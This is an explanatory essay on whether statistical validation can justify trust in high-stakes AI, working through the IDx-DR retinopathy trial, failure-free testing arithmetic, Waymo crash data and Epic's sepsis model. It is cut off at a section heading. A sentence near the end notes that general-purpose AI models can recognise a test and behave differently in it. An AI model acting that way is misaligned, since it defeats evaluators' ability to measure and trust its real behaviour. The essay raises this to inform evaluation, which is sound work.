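# Can statistical validation alone justify trust in high-stakes AI decisions?

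## What do statistical validation and justified trust mean?

Statistical validation means estimating how often a system is right by running it on a sample of cases and comparing its outputs with a reference standard, the best available account of the right answers. Medicine and engineering have long depended on it. It matters more in artificial intelligence because many AI systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but not how the system gets from one to the other. A doctor who doubts a colleague's diagnosis can ask for the reasoning, but a doctor who doubts a black box's diagnosis may have only its past performance to judge it by.

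People disagree about whether such a record is enough when an error could blind, kill or convict someone, partly because they use "validated" and "trust" to mean several different things. A well-documented medical trial helps distinguish these meanings.

### How a validation study works

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage caused by diabetes, and a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Treatment works best early, yet fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended. IDx-DR, a program from the company IDx, analyses photographs of the back of the eye and reports whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy, with no doctor checking the images. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic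 system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision.

The study enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye completed a four-hour course and then took two pictures of each eye. IDx-DR returned one of three outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient image quality. IDx paid for the study and its founder was the lead author, so it matters that an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results until the end.

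For the reference standard, professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes. Three expert readers at a Wisconsin reading centre graded these by majority vote, without seeing the software's outputs. Software engineers would call this panel a test oracle, meaning whatever determines whether an output counts as correct.

Comparing the two sets of verdicts gives two rates. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. A program that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity and be useless, which is why one rate is never enough. In the trial:

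- sensitivity = 173 flagged ÷ 198 with the disease = 87.4%
- specificity = 556 cleared ÷ 621 without it = 89.5%

The headline figures are slightly different, 87.2% and 90.7%. They come from a statistical model that adjusts specificity to account for recruiters seeking out high-risk patients from partway through the study.

Another 900 people would have produced somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2% for sensitivity and from 88.3% to 92.7% for specificity. The sensitivity interval is about twice as wide because it is based on only 198 people. Measuring very rare failures takes far larger samples. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the system as exceeding a goal of 85% sensitivity, and the point estimate does, but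 the interval extends below 85%. For sensitivity, the trial formally ruled out only values under 75%.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients were sampled, not for error in the reference standard, which can be larger. A nearly identical version of the software had scored 97% in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same images that the software saw. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of IDx-DR on patients in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System, in which sensitivity was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. Even the Wisconsin panel's readers, working from photographs, had spotted only 6 of the 19 trial patients whose retinal scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

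Another gap is that the main results exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. Of these, 40 had no complete panel grading, and the software rejected the other 33 people's images as too poor. If the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

Finally, a system's operational profile is the range of cases it will handle in use and how often each occurs. The trial's mix of cases was deliberately different from that of ordinary practice. Of the 819 people in the main analysis, 319 came from the search for high-risk patients. Of those 319, 32% had the disease, compared with 19% of the rest.

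IDx-DR is an early case, and its name and software have since changed. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, renamed it LumineticsCore in March 2023 and still sells it. The company's *LumineticsCore* page advertises results without specialist review, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 article, cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics. In June 2022 the FDA cleared a version with a new image-quality component. According to the filing on Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* page, the evidence was a retest on 850 participants from the original trial, with almost the same sensitivity and specificity. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* counts three FDA-cleared systems of this kind. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reported three pivotal studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS,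 in over 1,200 patients.

### Three claims that one result may support

Someone who cites the IDx-DR trial may be claiming that the system did well on the patients in the trial, that it will do well on future patients, or that its result for a particular patient should be acted on. People move from one claim to the next without noticing that each later claim needs additional premises.

The claim about these patients describes what has already happened. Supporting it requires an accurate count and a sound reference standard, and the trial provides both about as well as validation studies do.

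Applying the trial's results to future patients also requires assuming that the patients, operators, equipment and software will resemble those in the trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports how the system performed on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. The examiners could not obtain an image from 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%, so more than a third got no verdict. In the American trial, the software failed to give a verdict for only 4% of the patients whom the panel graded.

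The two studies differed in both procedure and patients. The American protocol allowed repeated attempts and pupil-dilating drops, which nearly a quarter of participants needed. The German one allowed neither drops nor retakes after the software had rejected an image, and half its patients had type 1 diabetes, compared with 7% in the American trial. The German result therefore does not contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that the trial's figures applied to the whole procedure, and that a clinic that changes the procedure cannot assume the same figures.

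Problems with this type of device may not come to light on their own. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists one adverse-event report for it in 2025, but a patient whom the software wrongly clears usually feels fine and has no reason to report anything.

Acting on an individual patient's result also requires knowing how likely that result is to be right. For a "detected" result, this is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, rather than the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. In the trial it was 72.7% (173 of 238), according to the FDA summary on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page. The negative predictive value, the corresponding figure for a "not detected" result, was 95.7%. Both depend on how common the disease is. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the trial's raw rates hold, the system flags about 87 of the sick patients and 94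 of the healthy ones. More than half of its positive results are then wrong, even though the software has not changed.

Even with the right predictive value, deciding what to do also depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on the alternative. A false alarm from IDx-DR leads to an examination by an eye specialist, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. A missed case delays diagnosis, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the next screening may catch it. On these grounds the FDA judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. If a "detected" result led straight to eye surgery, a predictive value of 72.7% would be unacceptable.

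Ophthalmologists also miss cases. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. A screening result also helps only if the patient follows up on it. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins and found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients going on to eye care.

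A further worry is whether a frequency in a group can ever justify a decision about one of its members. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over this for decades, and no trial data will settle it.

### Trust, justified trust and explanation

The philosopher Andrés Páez treats trust as a decision to accept an output and act on it. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argues that high accuracy and a clear explanation together are not enough to produce trust, because people also differ in their goals, resources and willingness to take risks. This concerns how trust arises, whereas justified trust is reliance for which there are good reasons. People can trust a system without good reasons, or withhold trust despite having them. Drivers have crashed by following wrong GPS directions, and a patient who dismisses a "detected" result merely because it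 came from a machine makes the opposite mistake. Surveys of how far users trust a system therefore provide little evidence of whether they should.

Explaining an output is also different from justifying it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description that people can follow of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. A justification is a reason to think the conclusion is correct. IDx-DR illustrates the difference. It has separate detectors for the typical signs of retinopathy, including exudates (deposits that leak from damaged vessels), and a further algorithm combines their outputs. Younger people often have a shiny membrane on the retina that can look like exudates, and Abràmoff and colleagues think this is probably why specificity was lower in patients under 65. If the software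 mistook the membrane for exudates, "the software detected exudates" would be a true explanation of the output, but it would not justify the diagnosis, because the patient has no exudates.

The reverse happens too. A long record of correct verdicts gives some reason to believe the next one, and explains nothing about it.

### Grounds for reliance

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, compared three ways of holding an AI system to account.

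Measured performance, which they call empirical evidence, can vindicate a system without explaining any single decision. Their example is an automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. Statistics may also be the only way to find some faults, such as subtle discrimination, that show up only in aggregate. But statistics cannot establish blame or innocence for a particular decision. Statistical validation also suits problems where people can state in advance exactly what counts as a good outcome, and can accept some bad outcomes in order to count them.

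Explanation is better suited to problems that nobody has fully specified or whose inputs may be wrong. It takes engineering effort and can reduce accuracy if designers have to reject a better solution because no one can explain it in human terms.

A theoretical guarantee is a proof that the system has some property. People rely on encryption because of such proofs, without needing a track record or an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues regard proof as the gold standard when both the problem and the solution can be fully formalized, but add that most real problems cannot be.

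Their concern was accountability, which often means working out what went wrong afterwards, whereas the decision to rely on a system has to be made beforehand. An explanation that a court finds invaluable two years later may not help a clinic that must decide today whether to switch the system on. Apart from this difference, the comparison applies well.

One can also add the assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Its evidence can include test results, explanations and proofs, and whoever writes the case has to explain why that evidence is enough.

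In practice, trust rests on a mix of statistical and other grounds. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it relied on the system's sensitivity and specificity but also required a hazard analysis, a training programme for operators, and a protocol for deciding which later software changes could affect safety.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

There is no agreed threshold for calling a decision high-stakes, but four features matter: how severe the harm from an error is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people the same error can affect, and who bears the harm.

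The stakes of using IDx-DR are high in some respects and lower in others. A missed case can eventually lead to blindness, which is severe and often permanent. But a single miss is usually recoverable, and nearly all the patients missed in the trial had moderate disease. By the panel's reading of the photographs, only one of the 25 had the vision-threatening form. Scale raises the stakes, because a flaw in the software affects patients in every clinic that installs it, while a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. If a fifth of 100,000 patients have the disease, a miss rate of one in eight gives 2,500 of them a false all-clear.

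Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that society rarely demands an explanation from people whose decisions affect only themselves. Investors need not explain losing their own money, but a client can ask why theirs was lost. The maker of IDx-DR takes on contractual liability in place of the clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This moves the financial cost of a mistake to the party best placed to prevent it. The patient still bears any loss of sight, but had no part in choosing the software and will probably never see the trial.

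## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

IDx-DR misses about one diseased patient in eight, so a trial with 198 such patients could measure its miss rate reasonably well. Systems that must almost never fail are harder to measure, because a test of any practical length will probably contain no failures. The tester then has to work out how much evidence of safety a failure-free test provides.

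### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each case with the same unknown probability p, and testers draw the cases independently from the operational profile. Neither assumption is safe in practice, but both are favorable to testing. The probability that the system handles n cases without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 100, the system would handle 300 cases without a failure only about 5% of the time. Testers who see no failures in 300 cases can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure probability above 1 in 100.

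For other values of n, the upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is approximately e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, has a table that uses the same multipliers. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table.

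| Failure probability to rule out | Clean tests, 95% confidence | Clean tests, 99% confidence | Tests for 95% confidence if one fails | Time for the 95% clean tests at an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 4 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 340,000 years |

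To show that a retinopathy screener misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 diseased patients, a trial would need to test it on 3,000 patients with the disease without a single miss. If the disease were as common among participants as it was in the IDx-DR trial, finding those 3,000 patients would mean examining more than 12,000 people.

If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, because it now depends on the probability of seeing either no failures or one. The tester therefore needs 58% more tests to establish the same bound. This holds only if the test plan allowed for a failure from the start. Testers who keep going after each failure until the results look good will be overconfident.

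When engineers find a dangerous fault, they fix it, which changes the program being tested. Daniels and Tudor point out that the count of failure-free runs then restarts at zero, unless someone can show that the earlier results are still valid after the change. Without that evidence, a system that fails on its 2,000th run and is repaired needs 3,000 new failure-free runs to meet the 1-in-1,000 target.

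### Why a clean record gives even odds

Most people want to know how likely the system is to get through the coming year without failing, and a bound on the failure probability doesn't quite answer that. The software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, addressed this question with Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (what the observer believes before the test) and updates it on the results.

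Let the system run continuously and fail at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. It survives t0 hours with probability e^(−λt0). A uniform prior treats every value of λ as equally plausible beforehand. After t0 clean hours, the observer's belief in each value is proportional to e^(−λt0), and rescaling so that the beliefs add up to 1 gives t0·e^(−λt0). The chance of surviving a further t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over those beliefs:

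∫ e^(−λt) · t0·e^(−λt0) dλ = t0 / (t0 + t)

A system that has run for t0 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t0 hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours without failure, or roughly 115,000 years. If the system failed once during the t0 hours, these probabilities are squared, so the even chance drops to one in four.

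Littlewood and Strigini concede that a uniform prior is unrealistic, since it makes a thousand failures an hour as plausible as one a century. So they also asked what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that works already gives the system a 46% chance before any testing, so the test adds only four percentage points.

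### One failure in a billion hours

Airliners are the usual example of an extreme requirement, with a typical target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An aircraft has many systems held to this target. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a single system meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

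In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The average wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

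Butler and Finelli then looked at two shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which predict how reliable a program will be after its latest fix from the pattern of failures during debugging. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of bug removal. Extending the trend, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Large faults appear before small ones, so each further gain requires more testing. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a military command and control system, where making the program 3.7 times as reliable took nearly 12 times as much testing.

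The other shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Testing also can't establish independence at the failure rates that matter. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal none, and the system could still be hundreds of times worse than a calculation assuming independence implied.

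Systems that are used rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli were writing about flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. By their figures, a system that people use once a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, could reach the same standard after about 1.3 years of testing. AI software that reads retinal photographs is closer to this case. Each test takes little computer time, so the obstacle is finding out whether each answer was right.

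Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and likewise observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the test oracle are correct. If the oracle is an expert panel that is wrong about one case in 1,000, a million graded cases cannot show that a system errs less than once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini still stood by their main conclusion, that some requirements are too strict for engineers to demonstrate before a system enters service. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and they rejected the common reading of their work that no software can be validated below one fixed failure rate.

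Some engineers object to any use of failure rates for software. Daniels and Tudor argue that a program either has a fault or does not, and that the same input in the same circumstances will always produce the same result. Those who use the statistics reply that the inputs that trigger a fault arrive at random times. That seems right, but Daniels and Tudor give good examples of programs where it doesn't help. Software that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run perfectly for 35,040 hours and fail on 29 February 2020. Even if the objection succeeds, it does not justify smaller tests, because it would make a clean record weaker evidence of safety than the formulas imply.

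One response is to rely less on the software. In the early 1990s, draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors did not let an operator assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the software was. Separate protection systems had to provide the rest of the plant's safety.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

This arithmetic has drawn the most public attention in driving, where data have since become available. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. The US then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than the human one. A hundred test cars driving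 day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, has now driven about that far. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Three months earlier, its published totals for each city added up to about 221 million. At that pace, it would have passed RAND's figure in early July.

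Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting every crash of a given severity regardless of fault. The crash counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
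| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain these gaps. Although there were only three crashes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. An outside study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police.

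The IIHS results varied more by city than that average suggests. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The researchers also had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study by Eric Teoh and colleagues, says that judging crashes this way is unsustainable as fleets grow, and it limits its results to the vehicles studied.

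The question of whether Waymo's cars have done better than the average local driver is settled for injuries on ordinary city streets, but several related questions remain open.

Deaths are the most important outcome, but Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. RAND's threshold of 275 million miles assumes a record with no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to nearly 580 million. The threshold also rests on a national average, while fatality rates vary a great deal from place to place.

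Some of the local results are also weaker than they look. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has had none. By the rule of three, having no crashes is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers only if human drivers would have had more than three over the same distance. Over Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, they would have had about two, so the cars may be no safer than people. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, so a record of no serious crashes there is good evidence that the cars are safer.

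The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has few miles, and the cities it covers see little snow. The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver in a modern car would be harder to beat. As a partial answer, Waymo cites insurance research with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with human-driven ones from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

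Those 271 million miles also pool results from many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo defends this as normal practice, since researchers who study automatic emergency braking also combine many manufacturers' versions. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much harm the service has prevented. But a strict tester would say that each new release starts with no miles, and that relying on the old record means trusting the company's engineering process not to make things worse. Waymo bases its decision to release new software on evidence other than crash statistics, then uses the mileage to check that decision.

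Matching the safety of human drivers may not be enough. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) suggest that the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than people. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the current toll, would be a disaster. Showing a tenfold improvement in the death rate would take about 3 billion miles without a death, or 15 years at Waymo's recent pace, and showing a hundredfold improvement would take 150 years.

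### Starting with some confidence

Airliners have an excellent safety record without having completed 115,000 years of testing. The even-odds result assumes that the observer knows only how the system did in the test, but engineers who have examined a flight control program's requirements, design and code know much more.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, set out how such knowledge might combine with testing. Their key idea is to ask how likely it is that the software has no dangerous faults at all, rather than how rarely it fails. If that probability is π, and a faulty system fails each run with probability q, then the chance of surviving N runs is

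π + (1 − π)(1 − q)^N

The second term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the first does not. A program that is 95% likely to be fault-free has at least a 95% chance of never failing, however long it runs. No amount of ordinary testing can establish such a lower bound.

Nobody knows q, so conservative Bayesian inference assumes the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed in 2013 how to find it. The worst case is somewhere between a very faulty system, which would probably have failed during the tests, and one with an extremely rare fault, which will probably survive the next period as well.

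Suppose 100 systems have been through the same rigorous engineering process, and 95 have no dangerous faults while 5 do. Each system undergoes n tests, and the question is whether those that pass will survive another 10n runs.

- In the worst case, a faulty system fails about once in every 4n runs. It then has a 78% chance of passing all n tests, so about 3.9 of the 5 faulty systems get through.
- All 95 fault-free systems pass too, which makes 98.9 in total.
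- A faulty system has less than a 9% chance of surviving the next 10n runs. Only about 0.3 of the 3.9 do so, along with all 95 fault-free ones.
- The chance that a system which passed will survive is therefore 95.3 ÷ 98.9, or about 96%.

Under the uniform prior the same clean tests gave 9%. Repeating the calculation for other levels of initial confidence gives the following.

| Prior confidence that the system is fault-free | Chance of n more clean runs, at worst | Chance of 10n more clean runs, at worst |
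|---|---|---|
| No such confidence (uniform prior, for comparison) | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as a tenfold gain, because n clean hours now support a prediction about the next 10n. This fairly describes how engineers might use the method, but it may overstate what testing contributes. An observer with 95% prior confidence could have promised at least a 95% chance of survival without running any tests, and the tests raise this to 96%. They add more over shorter periods, as the middle column shows, but most of the assurance still comes from the prior.

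With this method, a single failed test also removes the reason for confidence. It shows that the system is not among the 95, so it must be faulty, and the observer never claimed to know the failure rate of a faulty system. Under the rule of three, one failure meant only 58% more testing.

### Extending the claim year by year

Even a tenfold gain is little help with a target of a billion hours, because the tests would still have to last 100 million hours. Rushby and colleagues and, later, Bloomfield and Rushby propose reaching the target in stages, a method they call bootstrapping. The billion hours cover the whole life of every aircraft of a type. When the type enters service there are only a few aircraft, which might fly a total of 100,000 hours in the first year. Given 95% prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can support a prediction about that year. If the year passes without a failure,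 its 100,000 hours become further evidence for a prediction about the next year, when the fleet is larger. If total experience could grow elevenfold at every stage, five stages would take it from 10,000 hours to more than a billion. Real fleets grow more slowly, which makes the demands on each stage easier to meet.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised this kind of reasoning when only tests and accumulated experience support it. The even-odds result shows why he is right. Without prior confidence, a fleet has only a 50% chance of doubling its total experience without a failure. A company that expands on this basis takes that risk at each doubling, and getting through the last one without a failure is a poor reason to expand again. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts bootstrapping when justified prior confidence supports it.

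His other concern is that bootstrapping exposes the earliest users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated probability of failure is highest at the start, but they think bootstrapping is ethically sound because the estimate is low enough at every stage. They compare it to the British principle that operators must keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. The risk has to be tolerable on the first day, and experience then lowers the estimate.

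This answers the objection only if the initial 95% confidence was justified. The lower risk estimates that come later don't help an early passenger whose aircraft turns out to be in the remaining 5%. A mistake about the initial confidence is also most dangerous in the first year, when there is almost no other basis for trusting the aircraft.

Civil aviation's response to problems is a further safeguard. Airlines and manufacturers report and investigate incidents, and the authorities can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults substantially improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime. Bootstrapping therefore depends on an organisation that notices failures, which retinal screening may lack because missed cases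 seldom come to light.

### Where could the confidence come from for a learned model?

Even for conventional software, the 95% has weaker support than the calculations based on it. DO-178C, the main guidance for aviation software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and Rushby and colleagues interpret the purpose of this work as raising confidence that the software is fault-free. But they had no measured value for that confidence, so they proposed asking certifiers to estimate it or counting how many certified systems had never shown a relevant failure. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that hardly anyone had collected such evidence, including how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

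Faults are harder to rule out in learned models than in conventional software. Engineers write conventional software to a specification and can check the code against it line by line. A learned model gets its behaviour from training examples, and its inner workings are too opaque to check this way. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that it is currently infeasible to assure that such models are free of faults.

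Many of these systems are already known to fail. IDx-DR missed patients in its own trial, so the probability that it is free of faults is zero. The form of conservative Bayesian inference described above needs that probability to be greater than zero, so it can't be used here.

A developer could narrow the claim to faults that could cause failures of the severity in question, as Rushby and colleagues do. A car's vision system might then misread many things and still be free of faults that lead to a fatal crash. But somebody would have to show that it is free of them, and it is not clear how to do that for a model nobody can inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather place the confidence in simpler, conventionally engineered components that monitor the model and intervene when it malfunctions. The system as a whole can then warrant a high prior even though the model inside it cannot.

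Another possible source of evidence is the developer's record with earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an observer who starts with no opinion, a development process that has succeeded n times out of n has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. Reaching 95% therefore takes 18 successes in a row. Each of those systems must have proved ultra-reliable, which takes years of service to establish, and the new system must resemble them. There is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, let alone two trained models.

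Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the method more flexible by no longer requiring an opinion about whether the system is perfect. Assessors can instead say how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges, such as below 1 in 100,000. From any such statement and any record of successes and failures, Salako and Muhammad derive the worst-case chance that the system will handle a given number of future cases without failing. Assessors can therefore use the method on a model they know is imperfect, and a failure in testing lowers the worst-case chance without making the result useless.

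This weaker assumption does not guarantee a minimum chance of failure-free operation that holds however many cases follow. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 cases, and the model then passes 1,000 tests. Their result implies at least an 87% chance that the next 10,000 cases will be clean, compared with 96% for a system that is 95% likely to be fault-free. Over a million further cases, the guaranteed chance falls almost to zero, because even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about ten failures. The assessor also needs some reason for the initial 95% confidence. If that reason is testing alone, the rule of three requires 300,000 clean cases, so this approach does not avoid the need for extensive testing.

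Salako and Muhammad add two warnings about the word "conservative". The most pessimistic prior for one claim need not be the most pessimistic for another, so an assessor who changes the claim has to redo the calculation. The method is also conservative only about the assessor's prior beliefs, and it assumes that failures are independent. Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao had earlier relaxed that assumption and found that even slight dependence between successive outcomes can change the answer significantly.

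## When does measured accuracy fail to predict performance in use?

The calculations in the previous section turn a count of successes and failures into a prediction. Relying on that prediction means assuming that the test cases resemble the cases in use, that the system uses relevant features, that the reference standard is right, that the average reflects the cases people care about, and that one attempt at a task shows what repeated attempts would produce. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not make these assumptions true. Even ten million cases from the wrong population only show how accurate the system is for that population, which may differ from its accuracy in use.

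### Different patients, different accuracy

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which sells a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the first version on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

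The usual accuracy measure for such programs is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect program 1. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's own figure as 0.76 to 0.83.

Michigan researchers tested the program on 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical centre. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUC of 0.63. The program raised alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Only about 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

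Part of the gap came from a different definition of sepsis, discussed below. But the program's accuracy also depended on where hospitals used it, as one would expect from distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the program did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Across outside studies, its AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other prediction tools also had lower and more variable scores in outside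 studies than in the company's own.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The second version outperformed the first at all four. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

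| Health system | AUC | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold that catches 60% | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

These differences remained even though every site had adjusted the program to its own patients. A threshold of 14 at Michigan detected the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer there. Wong and colleagues suspect that the program is better at detecting infections patients have on arrival than those that begin in hospital.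 They advise every hospital to run its own validation. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

General-purpose AI models add a further difficulty, because they can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

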